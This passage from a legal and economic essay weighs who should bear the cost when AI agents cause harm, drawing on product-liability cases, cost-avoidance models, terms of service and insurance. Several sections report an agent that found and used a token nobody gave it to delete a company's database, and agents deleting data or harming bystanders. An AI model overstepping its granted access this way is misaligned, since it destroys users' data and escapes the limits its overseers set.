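### The argument applied to agents

An agent builder is much like Havir when it sells a finished tool that it could have shipped with a sandbox switched on. A model developer that sells only access to its model may be more like the tank maker, because it can't add a delay to someone else's database. This is a weaker defense if the fault is in the model itself, and it mostly disappears if the developer also sells the agent, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do.

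Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, thinks model developers can be held liable under product liability law even when other companies build the final product. She cites a California ruling that the maker of a component may be the only company an injured person can reasonably sue, or the one best able to make the product safe. A developer that disclaims responsibility for what others build could therefore still be liable for supplying a defective component.

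She also relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, a 2019 decision of the US Supreme Court. A manufacturer supplied turbines without asbestos, other companies added parts containing it, and people exposed to the asbestos sued the turbine maker. The Court held that such a maker can have a duty to warn. Sharkey suggests that, by analogy, the developer of an image generator might have to warn people or build safeguards once it learns that users are adapting the product to make sexual images of children. But the ruling came from maritime law, covered warnings rather than guards, and applied only where the product needed the dangerous part. It therefore fits an agent that can't do its job without broad access better than one whose user gave it more access than it needed.

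Sharkey's main argument is that a company that expects to pay for avoidable harm has a reason to test its product and add precautions before release. In a design case, the court can examine the product itself, which is easier than reconstructing what happened inside an AI company. Lawsuits also bring out information. American drugmakers must run trials before selling a drug, but some dangers appear only after many more people take it, and the Food and Drug Administration has limited staff to watch some 11,000 drugs. The threat of lawsuits gives drugmakers a reason to keep looking for dangers and to report what they find. Sharkey expects liability to do the same for AI, and sees it as a way to manage the risk while regulators learn enough to write good rules.

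Courts would first have to accept that an agent is a product, since they generally hold services only to reasonable care. Sharkey thinks they should ask whether the technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm. That test favors victims of a popular agent but is harder to apply to a specialized tool with a few hundred users.

Anat Lior thinks the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, a view close to Calabresi's rule. She also disputes the claim that AI is too opaque for the courts. She told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone, without the underlying data. A deletion that nobody requested might support the same inference, although the court would still have to decide which company was at fault.

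Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that courts should treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then owe damages without proof of carelessness or a defect. Under negligence, a developer could take every recognized precaution, release a dangerous system anyway and leave the victims with the loss, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for precautions that no court would know to demand. Weil also proposes punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe, because no company could pay for the catastrophe itself.

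Herbosch would move partway to strict liability with less change to the law. He thinks existing law mostly fits AI agents and argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Victims could then avoid the weighing of dangers against costs that a design claim usually involves. This would help people harmed by a badly trained model but not those harmed because a tool lacked a sandbox, which is a design choice.

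Another obstacle is that the rule the New Jersey court applied in *Bexiga* covers only physical harm to people and property. A crushed hand clearly qualifies, but a deleted database may not, and a lost place on a waiting list almost certainly does not.

### Whether the lawsuits are worth their cost

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, use the same kind of economic reasoning as Calabresi but conclude that lawsuits over many products do more harm than good. A company that injures its customers already loses sales, and for goods such as cars and drugs it must also obey safety regulations. The safety benefit of liability is only what it adds to these pressures, and researchers had found no measurable addition for the few widely sold products they had studied. Many victims also have insurance that covers some or all of their losses. For every dollar that reaches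 a victim, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

In the hosting company example, the benefit of liability depends on what the company would have done without the threat of lawsuits. With liability, society pays $500,000 for the delay, suffers $200,000 in remaining losses and spends at least $200,000 on lawyers, for a total of at least $900,000. That is much less than the $2 million in losses with no delay. But if fear of losing customers would have led the company to add the delay anyway, the total without liability would be $700,000, and lawsuits would only add legal bills.

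The PocketOS case gives this objection some support. Railway changed its API within days of Crane's post, without a court order. Publicity prompted the change, though only after the harm, and perhaps only because the victim could reach a large audience. The other half of the objection, that regulation already does much to make products safe, is weaker for agents. The United States has no safety rules for them comparable to those for cars and drugs, and Polinsky and Shavell themselves think liability is more useful where regulation and market pressure are weak.

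The evidence on safety is also limited. A few studies that find no effect don't show that there is none, particularly for products that regulators already watch closely.

John Goldberg of Harvard and Benjamin Zipursky of Fordham replied in the same journal (Goldberg and Zipursky 2010). They think the evidence falls far short of a case for abolishing product liability, and they reject the way their opponents frame the question. In an extract reproduced by Cleveland State University, they complain that many people dismiss product liability as "second-rate regulation or insurance". In their view, it also gives an injured person the power to hold the responsible company to account. Polinsky and Shavell had left fairness out of their calculation, as economists usually do. A government can't use Goldberg and Zipursky's argument to predict how many guards a lawsuit will produce, but the argument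 does explain why falling sales at Havir would have been a poor answer to Bexiga.

Liability could also discourage useful new products. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that courts find new technology harder to judge than old, and that a bias against unfamiliar risks could keep products that are safer overall off the market. This is a serious problem for Weil's proposal, under which a developer would pay for harms that nobody knew how to prevent. It matters less when a maker leaves out a guard that is already well understood, as the two-button control was in 1961 and as sandboxes and delayed deletion are today.

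Polinsky and Shavell accept a stronger case for liability when a company harms people who aren't its customers, because those people can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Their examples are fishermen after an oil spill and homeowners near a chemical plant that explodes. A business that someone else's agent breaks into is in the same position, and it may well have the money and records to sue.

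The person at the head of the gym's waiting list probably won't sue, because a lawyer would cost far more than a place in a class is worth and the person may never discover the loss. Where agents cause many small harms like this, makers will rarely have to pay for them in court, so the threat of a lawsuit will give them little reason to build a guard.

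## The case for leaving the choice and the cost with the user

The argument for maker liability used an invented hosting company whose 100,000 customers each had the same small chance of losing $20,000. People who would leave guards to the user start from the fact that customers differ. Some keep only test data that they could rebuild in an afternoon, while others keep the only copy of a firm's accounts.

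Suppose that 80,000 of those customers would lose $500 each if an agent deleted their data, and the other 20,000 would lose $98,000 each. The average loss is still $20,000, and the yearly chance of a deletion is still one in 1,000. This time the guard is an approval prompt, which stops nine in ten deletions but takes up $50 worth of each customer's time a year. If everyone has to use it, customers give up $5 million in time to avoid $1.8 million in losses. If they can choose, and know which group they belong to, only the 20,000 with valuable data will switch it on, giving up $1 million in time to avoid $1.76 million in losses.

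Choice helps here because the guard takes time from each user separately, so anyone who opts out saves their own time. The delayed deletion in the earlier example, by contrast, cost the company $500,000 however many customers used it, so letting some of them opt out would save almost nothing.

The maker could not easily tell which customers need a guard. It ships the same agent to a student renaming photographs and to a bookkeeper paying invoices, and it doesn't know which of the files, accounts and credentials the agent can reach would be expensive to lose. The law firm Wilson Elser pointed out in *Optional safety features let the sophisticated purchaser decide* (2014) that a guard that suits one job can add danger in another. For example, an approval prompt protects a company whose agent tidies its files, but if the agent's job is to cut off intruders, a prompt at three in the morning leaves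 an intruder connected until somebody wakes up and approves the cutoff.

### What the woodworkers asked for

Only about 15 percent of the comments on the 2017 table-saw proposal favored regulation. Many hobbyists and professionals told CPSC that people who use a table saw should use common sense and accept the risk, and that the government should not regulate consumers' choices. Most of them wanted saws with AIM, the system that stops the blade when it detects a hand, to stay on the market. Some had already paid for the guard themselves by buying a SawStop, but still wanted other people to be free to buy a saw without it.

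The comment count is weak evidence of public opinion, because people who write to a federal agency about table saws are not a fair sample of table saw owners. But the comments contain an argument that CPSC never fully answered. Several commenters wanted the agency to measure risk per cut or per hour of use instead of per saw, and pointed out that people make millions of cuts every year without incident. CPSC replied that it had no adequate data on cuts or hours.

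Some owners use their saws far more than others, which affects whether a guard is worth its price. CPSC put the benefit of AIM at $3,503 over the life of an average bench saw and expected it to raise prices by $285 to $700. If injuries rise in step with use, AIM is worth a $700 increase only on a saw that runs at least roughly a fifth as much as the average one. For a $285 increase, the threshold is about a twelfth, and someone who builds one bookcase a year could fall below both.

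CPSC also answered that an accident doesn't prove carelessness, since anyone can get tired or distracted, or lose control of the wood in a kickback. This is a good reply to anyone who thought common sense would keep them safe, but not to a woodworker who knew he might slip and preferred to take the chance.

The Office of Advocacy, an independent office within the Small Business Administration (SBA) that represents small firms before federal agencies, suggested a compromise. Its *Advocacy Comments on Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017) warned that the rule would drive out most if not all small manufacturers, and suggested letting manufacturers keep selling saws without AIM as long as they also sold a model with it.

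CPSC considered a similar plan that would require each firm to make at least one guarded model of each type of saw it sold, but objected that this would address only some of the injuries and might be harder to enforce. In its 2024 letter to CPSC, the Office complained that the agency had not quantified this or any other alternative. The complaint is fair because the value of an optional guard depends on how many people would buy it, which CPSC had not estimated.

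The compromise would have done more for buyers than for small manufacturers. A small firm could have redesigned one model instead of its whole range, at $100,000 to $700,000 per model, but it would still have needed a license for AIM or a system of its own. The Office reported that the patent holder had been unwilling to license on affordable terms. It also asked CPSC to consider exempting portable saws, because small firms had said most accidents happened on larger ones, but CPSC estimated that bench saws, the portable type, caused about 61 percent of the injuries.

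An equivalent rule for agents would require every maker to offer a sandbox but let them ship it switched off. Once a maker has written the sandbox, adding it to every copy costs almost nothing more. Users who left it off would therefore save little money and would mainly gain speed and convenience.

### A bus without an alarm

In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), New York's highest court gave legal force to a buyer's choice to decline a safety device. On September 26, 1988, a coworker backing up a school bus in a parking yard hit and severely injured Concetta Scarangella, a driver for the Huntington Coach Corporation. The bus was one of ten that Huntington had bought that year from Thomas Built Buses. Thomas had offered an alarm that sounded whenever a driver shifted into reverse, but Huntington had turned it down.

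Huntington's president, Kevin Clifford, had worked there for more than 30 years and had been president of the state's association of school bus owners. He testified that he knew about the alarm and decided against it because "it screams." The yard was in a residential neighborhood where the company already had trouble over noise, and parking about 100 buses took a lot of backing up. He told his drivers to be careful and to sound the ordinary horn instead, but Scarangella testified that she heard no horn.

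She sued Thomas, arguing that every school bus needs the alarm because a driver in reverse always has a large blind spot. She offered no other evidence on the point. The trial judge kept the claim from the jury, and the Court of Appeals agreed. It held that a product sold without an optional safety device is not defective if three conditions are met:

- The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and actually knows that the device is available.
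- There are normal circumstances in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the device.
- The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without the device in the use the buyer has in mind.

The court reasoned that such a buyer can compare risk and usefulness better than the maker can. Calabresi would ask who could prevent the accident at the lowest cost, and here that may well be the buyer. The alarm's main drawback depended on where the buses would park, which Clifford knew and Thomas had no particular reason to know.

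American courts have not settled on this approach. In *Bexiga*, a New Jersey court refused to let a maker leave it to the buyer to provide a necessary guard. But the legal scholar Ausness found in the *Arkansas Law Review* that the law often lets makers sell safety equipment as an option. David Owen, who wrote a textbook on product liability, called the case law "muddled and quite sparse," according to In Compliance Magazine.

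### A rented loader without a door

Twenty years after *Scarangella*, the same court considered in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* (2019) whether its rule still applied when the buyer rents the machine to someone else. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote for a majority of six.

Elias Fasolas rented a Bobcat loader, a small ride-on machine with hydraulic arms, a front bucket and an open cab, to clear land on his family's property. A nine-foot tree, still rooted, slid past the bucket into the cab and crushed him. Bobcat sold an optional kit with a thick plastic door for $800 to $1,000, but the rental company, Taylor, had not bought it. Bobcat didn't recommend the door for bucket work. It had designed the bucket for moving soil and loose debris, and the door would have blocked the operator's view and made it harder to get out.

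The judge told the jury to consider whether the loader was reasonably safe "to be put in the rental market." The jury awarded $1 million and put half the fault on Taylor and a quarter each on Bobcat and its distributor. An appeals court upheld the award in 2017, holding that a maker could not use the *Scarangella* defense when it sold to a rental company.

The Court of Appeals rejected that limit. DiFiore wrote that a rental company may know its customers well enough to judge which guards they need, and can refuse to rent a machine for the wrong job. Taylor also had a financial reason to prevent injuries, because injured customers could sue it. The loader took up to 150 attachments, and DiFiore worried that requiring every safety device on every rental machine could price out occasional users.

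The ruling left some limits in place. The rental company must still meet all three conditions, and its lack of control over how customers use the machine counts against the maker but doesn't decide the case. Bobcat won a new trial on the design claim rather than a dismissal. It was doubtful that Taylor knew about the door, since the delivery checklist didn't name it.

Judge Jenny Rivera, who dissented, wanted a stricter limit. In her view, the choice should excuse the maker only if the person making it uses the machine or controls where and how it runs. Taylor did neither. She wrote that a weekend gardener who gets a five-minute explanation at the counter can't do the analysis that the law normally expects of the manufacturer.

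A business that sets up an agent for its customers is much like Taylor. It picks the guards, and the customers may never see which ones it turned down. But it usually keeps more control than a rental shop, because it can still limit and watch what the agent does after a customer starts using it. So even on Rivera's view, some deployers could make a choice that excuses the maker.

### A developer and a beginner

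The *Scarangella* conditions were written for physical machines, but they also distinguish sensibly between users of agents. A programmer might run a coding agent overnight in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that she can delete in the morning, and turn off the approval prompts because nobody will be awake to answer them. She understands the tool and knows what the prompts do. Her virtual machine holds no passwords and no data worth keeping, so working without prompts there is normal and fairly safe. She can check all this, but the maker can't. If the agent wrecks her night's work, the maker has a good argument that she should bear the loss.

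By contrast, a shop owner who installs an agent to answer his email and has never heard of a sandbox hasn't declined that guard. In a New York case about a truck, the buyer testified that he "didn't know" a backup alarm was available, and that was enough to leave the maker's defense in dispute. The shop owner also can't weigh the risk that the agent will delete something if that has never occurred to him.

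PocketOS falls somewhere between the two. Crane is a professional, but by his account Railway's screen didn't show what his token could do. Railway also didn't offer a delay on API deletions, so he had no chance to refuse one.

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) argues for a similar scale, in which users bear more responsibility for using a tool the better able they are to make an informed decision about it. A doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on the tool anyway should carry some of the blame. Herbosch warns that if developers had to pay for that kind of misuse, they might hold back imperfect tools that do a lot of good when used properly. He only partly supports the user-choice position, because he thinks the developer is generally best placed to prevent harm.

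### Agents as power tools

Software developers often argue for user responsibility by comparing agents to workshop machinery. In *Agents are power tools*, an essay for GitHub's research group GitHub Next, De Halleux compares an agent to a chainsaw, which is fast, useful and dangerous in careless hands. He wants people to stop treating agents as teammates, learn where they fail, and "use the right safeguards for the job." For regular production work, he recommends something closer to a stationary saw in a mill, with the setup and limits fixed in advance. He doesn't discuss who should pay after an accident, but his advice assumes the people doing the work will choose the safeguards.

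AI Village's *Agents Are Powertools*, an essay from a security community, goes further and concludes that people should be trained before they use agents. Its author learned to use woodworking machines from a man who was still in bandages after losing most of a finger and half a thumb. The essay's main technical point is that a sandbox protects the computer but doesn't stop an agent from misusing access that the user gave it. If someone connects an agent to their email, the agent can still delete messages from inside the sandbox.

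That is correct about sandboxes, but the author goes too far in concluding that more layers of security can't control an agent such as OpenClaw. An access token that allows reading email but not deleting it would prevent the deletion whatever the model outputs, and a trash folder outside the agent's control would make it reversible. The author also praises phone systems that ask users to approve an app's exact permissions. Users can make that choice only because Apple or Google built the mechanism.

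The author also admits that users can't foresee every rule an agent needs. For example, nobody would think to tell a human assistant not to delete all their email. The author warns that even experts "are losing fingers," so training seems like a weak substitute for a guard.

The comparison is also flawed because an agent with a command line may approach a task in a way its user never considered. In a blog post called *AI agents are power tools*, a software developer observes that a table saw "will cut whatever you feed it, exactly where you guide it." A skilled operator knows where the blade is and can keep his hands away from it. The agent at PocketOS, by contrast, searched for a token that nobody had given it.

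### What the terms of service say about losses

Makers already put much of this risk on users by contract. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users decide what access, authority and instructions to give its agents, which it calls dots, and are responsible for what the agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Users must also set limits, review the agents' actions and provide oversight suited to the possible consequences. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in such documents, dates these duties to September 30, 2026.

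The clause matches the argument from knowledge because it gives responsibility to the person who controls the access. It is less clear how it would apply to an agent that found a credential by itself. OpenAI would probably say the agent had acted on the user's behalf, and the user would reply that he had never given it that access.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all the actions Claude takes for them. The terms cover individual subscriptions but not business use through Anthropic's API. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and limits its total liability to $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120, however large the loss. Anthropic acknowledges in the terms that some jurisdictions don't allow such limits.

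Users agree to indemnify Anthropic, which means repaying it for claims and legal costs that arise from their use. Someone who never accepted the terms can still sue Anthropic, but Anthropic can then try to recover the money from the user.

A defender of these terms would point out that they keep the price down. A $20 subscription can't include insurance for a company's database, and a firm that wants that insurance can buy it elsewhere. OpenAI's terms for businesses divide the risk more precisely, though only for intellectual property. OpenAI promises to cover certain infringement claims unless the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. A maker could offer the same deal for agents by covering losses as long as the user keeps the guards on.

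Users may be able to choose between guards, but at present they have little choice about who bears the loss when a guard fails. The Loyal Agents project compared the consumer terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and put all four in the same category, with no material difference for people who paid.

### Hidden risks and other people's losses

A user's choice to go without a guard deserves respect only if the user can see the danger. Anyone can see that a saw blade cuts, and Ausness notes that American law doesn't require makers to warn about hazards the average consumer should already know. But a user can't tell by looking at an access token that it allows an agent to delete a database. Makers could make such dangers easier to see by showing what an agent can reach and change before it starts, and the argument for user choice is stronger where they do.

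Better information would not help people who had no part in the choice. The woodworkers who wrote to CPSC mostly defended a right to risk their own fingers. That reasoning can't justify Andrew's agent removing a stranger from a waiting list, however well Andrew understood the software. *Scarangella* is an uncomfortable precedent because Clifford declined the alarm but one of his drivers was hurt. New York's court was willing to assume that he had considered his employees' safety. Andrew had no similar reason to consider the person at the top of the waiting list.

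The best answer from the user-choice side is to make users pay for the harm their agents do to others, as Schneier proposes for those who deploy agents. Users who expect to pay will count other people's losses along with their own when deciding whether to switch on a guard. This could work well for a large company with money and a reputation to protect. But a student whose agent damages a hospital's computer network could not pay for the damage, so a maker's contractual right to recover the money from the student would be worth almost nothing.

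## The case for dividing the cost by who controls the risk

Either a deletion delay by Railway or better care of the token by PocketOS would probably have saved the database. But across many accidents, each precaution would stop some that the other missed. A delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time, and a token with narrow permissions doesn't prevent mistakes within the task. People who favor dividing the cost want the maker, the deployer and the user each to pay for the risks they control, so that all of them have a reason to take precautions.

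### When both sides can prevent an accident

In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell models accidents that both the injurer and the victim can make less likely. His goal is to minimize the sum of what both sides spend on precautions and the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider principle fits accidents that either side could prevent completely, so paying for both precautions would be a waste. Shavell warns that the principle can mislead, because in most real situations both sides should take some precautions. For example, people getting out of a parked car should look before they open the door. Cyclists needn't ride slowly enough to stop for every door, but they should still use lights at night.

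Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's mistaken deletions cost each user an average of $1,000 a year. The maker can add a delay on deletions for $100 per user. The user can spend $80 worth of time keeping powerful tokens away from the agent.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Maker's guard only | $100 | $400 | $500 |
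| User's care only | $80 | $600 | $680 |
| Both | $180 | $150 | $330 |

A court looking for the single cheapest cost avoider would choose the maker and stop at $500, even though another $80 of care by the user would save $250 once the guard is in place.

### What each liability rule produces

If nobody is liable and buyers can't tell which agents have the guard, the maker gains nothing by adding it. Users bear their own losses, so if they know enough about the danger, they spend $80 on care to save $400, and the total cost is $680. If they think nothing can go wrong, the total is $1,000. Buyers who could compare products would pay $100 more for a guard that saves a careful user $450, and the total would fall to $330 without any lawsuits.

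Under strict liability with no defense, the maker pays for every loss and adds the guard. Users get full compensation, so they have no financial reason to be careful, and the total cost is $500.

Under a negligence rule, a court would expect the maker to have the guard. The maker adds it for $100 because without it, the maker would owe careful users an average of $600. The maker then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so users spend $80 to cut their own losses from $400 to $150. The total cost, including those remaining losses, is $330.

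Strict liability with a defense for user carelessness also produces a total cost of $330. Careless users lose their claims, so users spend $80 on care to avoid bearing $400. The maker must compensate careful users, so it spends $100 to cut the damages it owes from $600 to $150.

| Rule | Maker adds guard | User takes care | Total cost | Who bears the remaining loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
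| No liability, buyers can't see the risk | No | Yes | $680 | User |
| Strict liability, no defense | Yes | No | $500 | Maker |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | $330 | User |
| Strict liability with a defense | Yes | Yes | $330 | Maker |

Who bears the last $150 makes little difference to customers, since a maker that has to pay it will add it to the price.

These results may not hold if users misjudge the risk. *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability*, a chapter from a textbook by Cooter and Ulen, gives the example of power tools. Both makers and users can prevent accidents, but if users assume an accident will never happen, only makers are likely to take precautions. In the deletion example, users who see no danger take no care, so the defense for user carelessness defeats their claims. The maker no longer owes damages and leaves out the guard, which raises the total to $1,000. A defense that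 only reduced the user's damages would work better. The maker would still add the guard if it expected to pay more than a sixth of the losses, and the total would be $500.

Courts also need to know what each side did. A user's settings leave a record, but it is hard to tell whether the user read an approval prompt before accepting it. Shavell explains that people who don't bear the loss themselves skimp on precautions that courts can't observe. If the important hidden precautions are the user's, this favors a negligence rule, under which the user bears the loss whenever the maker has been careful. It favors strict liability if they are the maker's, such as research into making a model less likely to use a credential that nobody gave it.

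Splitting every loss in half would avoid these questions, and with the numbers above it would still produce $330. But each side would get only half the benefit of its own precautions. If the user's care cost $130 instead of $80, it would still be worth taking, since it saves $250 once the guard is in place. A user who bore half the loss would save only $125 and wouldn't take that care. *Reforming Torts and Reducing Accidents* (Friedman, 2018) describes a rule under which each side's share depends on how much care it took, and the court doesn't have to find that either should have acted differently.

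### When the victim is a bystander

Suppose the agent in the example harms bystanders who, like the stranger on the gym's waiting list, can do nothing to prevent the harm. Without liability, neither the maker nor the user has a selfish reason to take precautions, so the total is $1,000 instead of $680.

If only the maker has to pay, the maker adds the guard but the user takes no care, for a total cost of $500. If only the user has to pay, the result depends on the user's knowledge and money. A user with money who can tell which agents have the guard will choose one of them and take care, for a total of $330. A user who can't tell will take care but not get the guard, for a total of $680. A user with nothing to lose may neither take care nor choose an agent with the guard.

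Courts can still reach a total cost of $330. Under negligence, they would hold the maker liable for leaving out the guard and the user liable for careless use. Both would take their precautions, and bystanders would bear the remaining $150. Under strict liability, courts could make the maker compensate every bystander and let it recover the money from careless users. Both would again take their precautions, but the maker would bear the $150 and add it to the price.

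Who bears that last $150 matters here because it affects whether people use the agent. Under negligence, someone who would gain $200 a year from the agent will use it because the precautions cost only $180, even though the full cost to everyone is $330. Under strict liability, the same person would have to pay the full $330 and would decide not to use it. Shavell concludes that negligence controls how carefully people do something but not how much of it they do. The difference between the two rules is large for activities such as blasting, which stay dangerous even when people are careful, and small for activities such as mowing a lawn. An agent that can break into other people's systems is more like blasting than an agent that sorts photographs is.

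### Liability by level of autonomy

Courts need a way to tell who had control before they can divide the cost by it. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, takes British law on self-driving vehicles as a model. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a vehicle is not criminally liable for how it drives itself, and responsibility moves to the manufacturer or software developer. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 protects the user from civil claims in the same situation. An insurer pays the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the accident. The driver becomes responsible again after the vehicle hands back control with enough warning.

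Interface sorts AI agents into five levels based on how broad their tasks are, what outside systems they can reach, and whether the user or the agent decides when and how to act. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user bears most of the liability. At level 5, the agent decides what to do and does it with little human involvement, and the developers bear most of the liability. Interface counts both the company that trained the model and the company that built the software around it as developers. It would often hold them jointly responsible, because a victim can't easily tell which of them was at fault.

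The division of responsibility between users and developers is less clear at the middle levels. The brief's summary starts moving responsibility to developers at level 3, but its main text leaves it with users. Strict liability might be appropriate at level 4, depending on whether the agent has built-in checks, such as requiring approval for payments. This would give developers a reason to add them.

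The comparison with vehicles is weak in two places. First, Britain requires someone to authorize a self-driving vehicle before it goes on the road, so its user can rely on that approval. Agents have no equivalent, so Interface wants users to keep a duty to choose them carefully. Second, a carmaker decides how autonomous its car is, but a user can make a coding agent more autonomous by switching off the approval prompts. If less control always meant less liability, users could protect themselves by supervising less. Interface recognizes this danger and wants neither side to be "fully off the hook." When it published the brief in April 2025, self-driving vehicles were also not yet in use on British roads, so it had no practical experience to learn from.

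### What agency law adds

Agency law covers people who act on someone else's behalf, such as employees. The person they act for, called the principal, is often liable for the harm they do, depending on how much control the principal has over their work. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that applying this rule directly to AI would reward operators for giving up control.

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Access to safety-test results and the power to change how the agent works can show that a party was able to prevent the harm. An operator that could have supervised its agent but chose not to would therefore remain liable. But the party best able to prevent the harm can be different from the one with the most resources, as when a small firm leaves a token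 exposed and a large laboratory supplies the model. A court that gave much weight to resources would make the laboratory pay for a risk it didn't control.

American agency law also holds principals liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the people who act for them. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) discusses how such a rule could apply to users, who would have to match their supervision to the task. An agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday.

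People are usually liable only for harm they could have foreseen, which may protect many users. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and that users can't foresee them all. But this protection should shrink as the common failures become better known. A firm that had read about PocketOS would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent using a token it found in a file. Kolt doubts that the foreseeability requirement suits agents at all, because they are so unpredictable.

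### Insurance

The maker, deployer and user can each insure against their share of the risk. Insurance could weaken their reason to take care, since the insurer would pay for an accident. Shavell writes in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that the effect depends on what the insurer can observe.

Suppose the maker in the deletion example has added the guard and the user buys insurance against the remaining losses. Leaving aside administrative expenses, an insurer that can see how users behave will charge careful ones $150 and careless ones $400. Users will then spend $80 on care to save $250 on premiums. If the insurer can't tell careful users from careless ones, fully insured users will stop taking care, and everyone's premium will rise to $400. Insurers deal with this by leaving part of each loss with the customer. Here, users would have to bear at least 32 percent of their losses for care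 to be worth the $80.

Agents may be fairly easy to insure in this respect, because an insurer can ask for records of which guards were on and what access the agent had. Users would also learn something about a danger they can't judge for themselves if the insurer offered a discount for using a sandbox. The insurer still couldn't see whether anyone read the approval prompts.

Insurance can also get money to victims before anyone has settled who was at fault. After paying a claim, an insurer usually takes over the victim's right to sue, and Interface proposes such a scheme for agents. Companies with lawyers and technical staff would then argue over who controlled the risk. But an uninsured bystander would benefit only if someone else had to carry insurance, as British law requires for vehicles.

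### Proving who had control

After an accident, it can be hard to work out who could have prevented it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risks. A bystander may not even know that an agent was involved.

If few victims can identify the maker, liability gives the maker much less reason to add a guard. In the example, when users are careful, the guard saves a strictly liable maker $450 in expected damages. If only one victim in five can trace the harm to the maker, the guard saves it just $90, so it won't spend $100 on one. Shavell explains that courts can correct for this by raising damages in proportion, here to five times the harm. That restores the maker's incentive but leaves the other four victims uncompensated.

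Better records would help more of them. Kolt discusses proposals for logs of what agents do and for identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an activity. Logs can also show what a company knew. *Operational Agency* (2026) would have courts treat a developer as knowing about any risk that its own logs or internal assessments had identified. A developer might respond by keeping fewer records, which is a good reason to make logging a legal duty.

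Railway's log of the deletion command couldn't show whether the model, Cursor's software or the exposed token was most to blame. A model's written reasoning may not show this either, because it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

### When each party blames the next

When several parties are involved, each can blame another, and a jury may not divide the blame according to who controlled the risk. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented accidents, one of which involved lost data. They first let participants assign fault to the AI system, and 36 percent did so. They then explained that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again. In 27 to 73 percent of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some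 of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim instead of the deployer.

The participants read short descriptions and didn't deliberate with one another, so real juries may behave differently. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) also found that participants blamed the user less for an accident when the experimenters added a developer to the account. Their view of the AI hardly changed.

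One remedy is joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full damages from any defendant who shares the fault. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a jury assigns 1 percent of the fault to the victim, 1 percent to a wealthy deployer and 98 percent to a user with no money. If each party owes only its own share, the victim gets $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the deployer, which can then try to recover the user's share. Nguyen and colleagues propose this rule for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Gabison and Xian note that courts already apply it when they can't separate the causes of a harm.

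This departs from the principle that each party should pay for the risks it controls, since the deployer in the example pays almost everything for 1 percent of the fault. The best defense is that somebody has to bear the share of a user who can't pay, and the victim usually had even less control than the deployer. A 2026 Colorado law instead divides fault between developers and deployers according to their relative responsibility, but it covers only discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems helped to make.

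### Open-weight models

The developer of an open (or open-weight) model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and can't add a guard to copies on other people's computers. The developer may also be in another country, have little money or no longer exist. Nguyen and colleagues leave the split between developer and deployer to contracts because they assume both are likely to be companies that can negotiate. But someone who downloads a free model may never deal with its developer.

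Strict liability could even make such models more attractive. In the deletion example, it adds $250 to the price of a guarded agent to cover the guard and the remaining losses. An agent built on a free model whose developer nobody can sue may not include that charge, so users who don't see the risk have a reason to switch.

Economists call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it causes. Shavell notes that such parties take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. One response is to extend liability to someone who has some control over them. For an open-weight model, this could be the company that hosts it or the company that sells an agent built on it. Both are easier to reach than an unknown developer, and they would often meet Kolt's test of ability and resources as well.

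Many guards also work without the model developer's help. A sandbox, a token with narrow permissions or a delay on deletions is outside the model's weights, so an agent builder or an online service can provide it. In the example, the guard saves a careful user $450, so it would be worth buying from another company even at four times the maker's cost.

The hardest case is a person with little money who runs an open-weight model at home and harms a bystander. No company has hosted the model or sold the agent, and the user can't pay. Shavell's other responses include requiring people to have minimum assets before they engage in a risky activity, but a government would struggle to enforce that against everyone with a computer. Without compulsory insurance or a public fund, the victim would bear the loss.

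## When a missing guard counts as a design defect

In the deletion example, a court would already know that the maker should have added the guard. Real courts have to work this out after an accident, with incomplete figures. To decide whether a missing guard makes a design defective, most American courts use a risk-utility test, which weighs the design's dangers against its benefits and the cost of a safer design.

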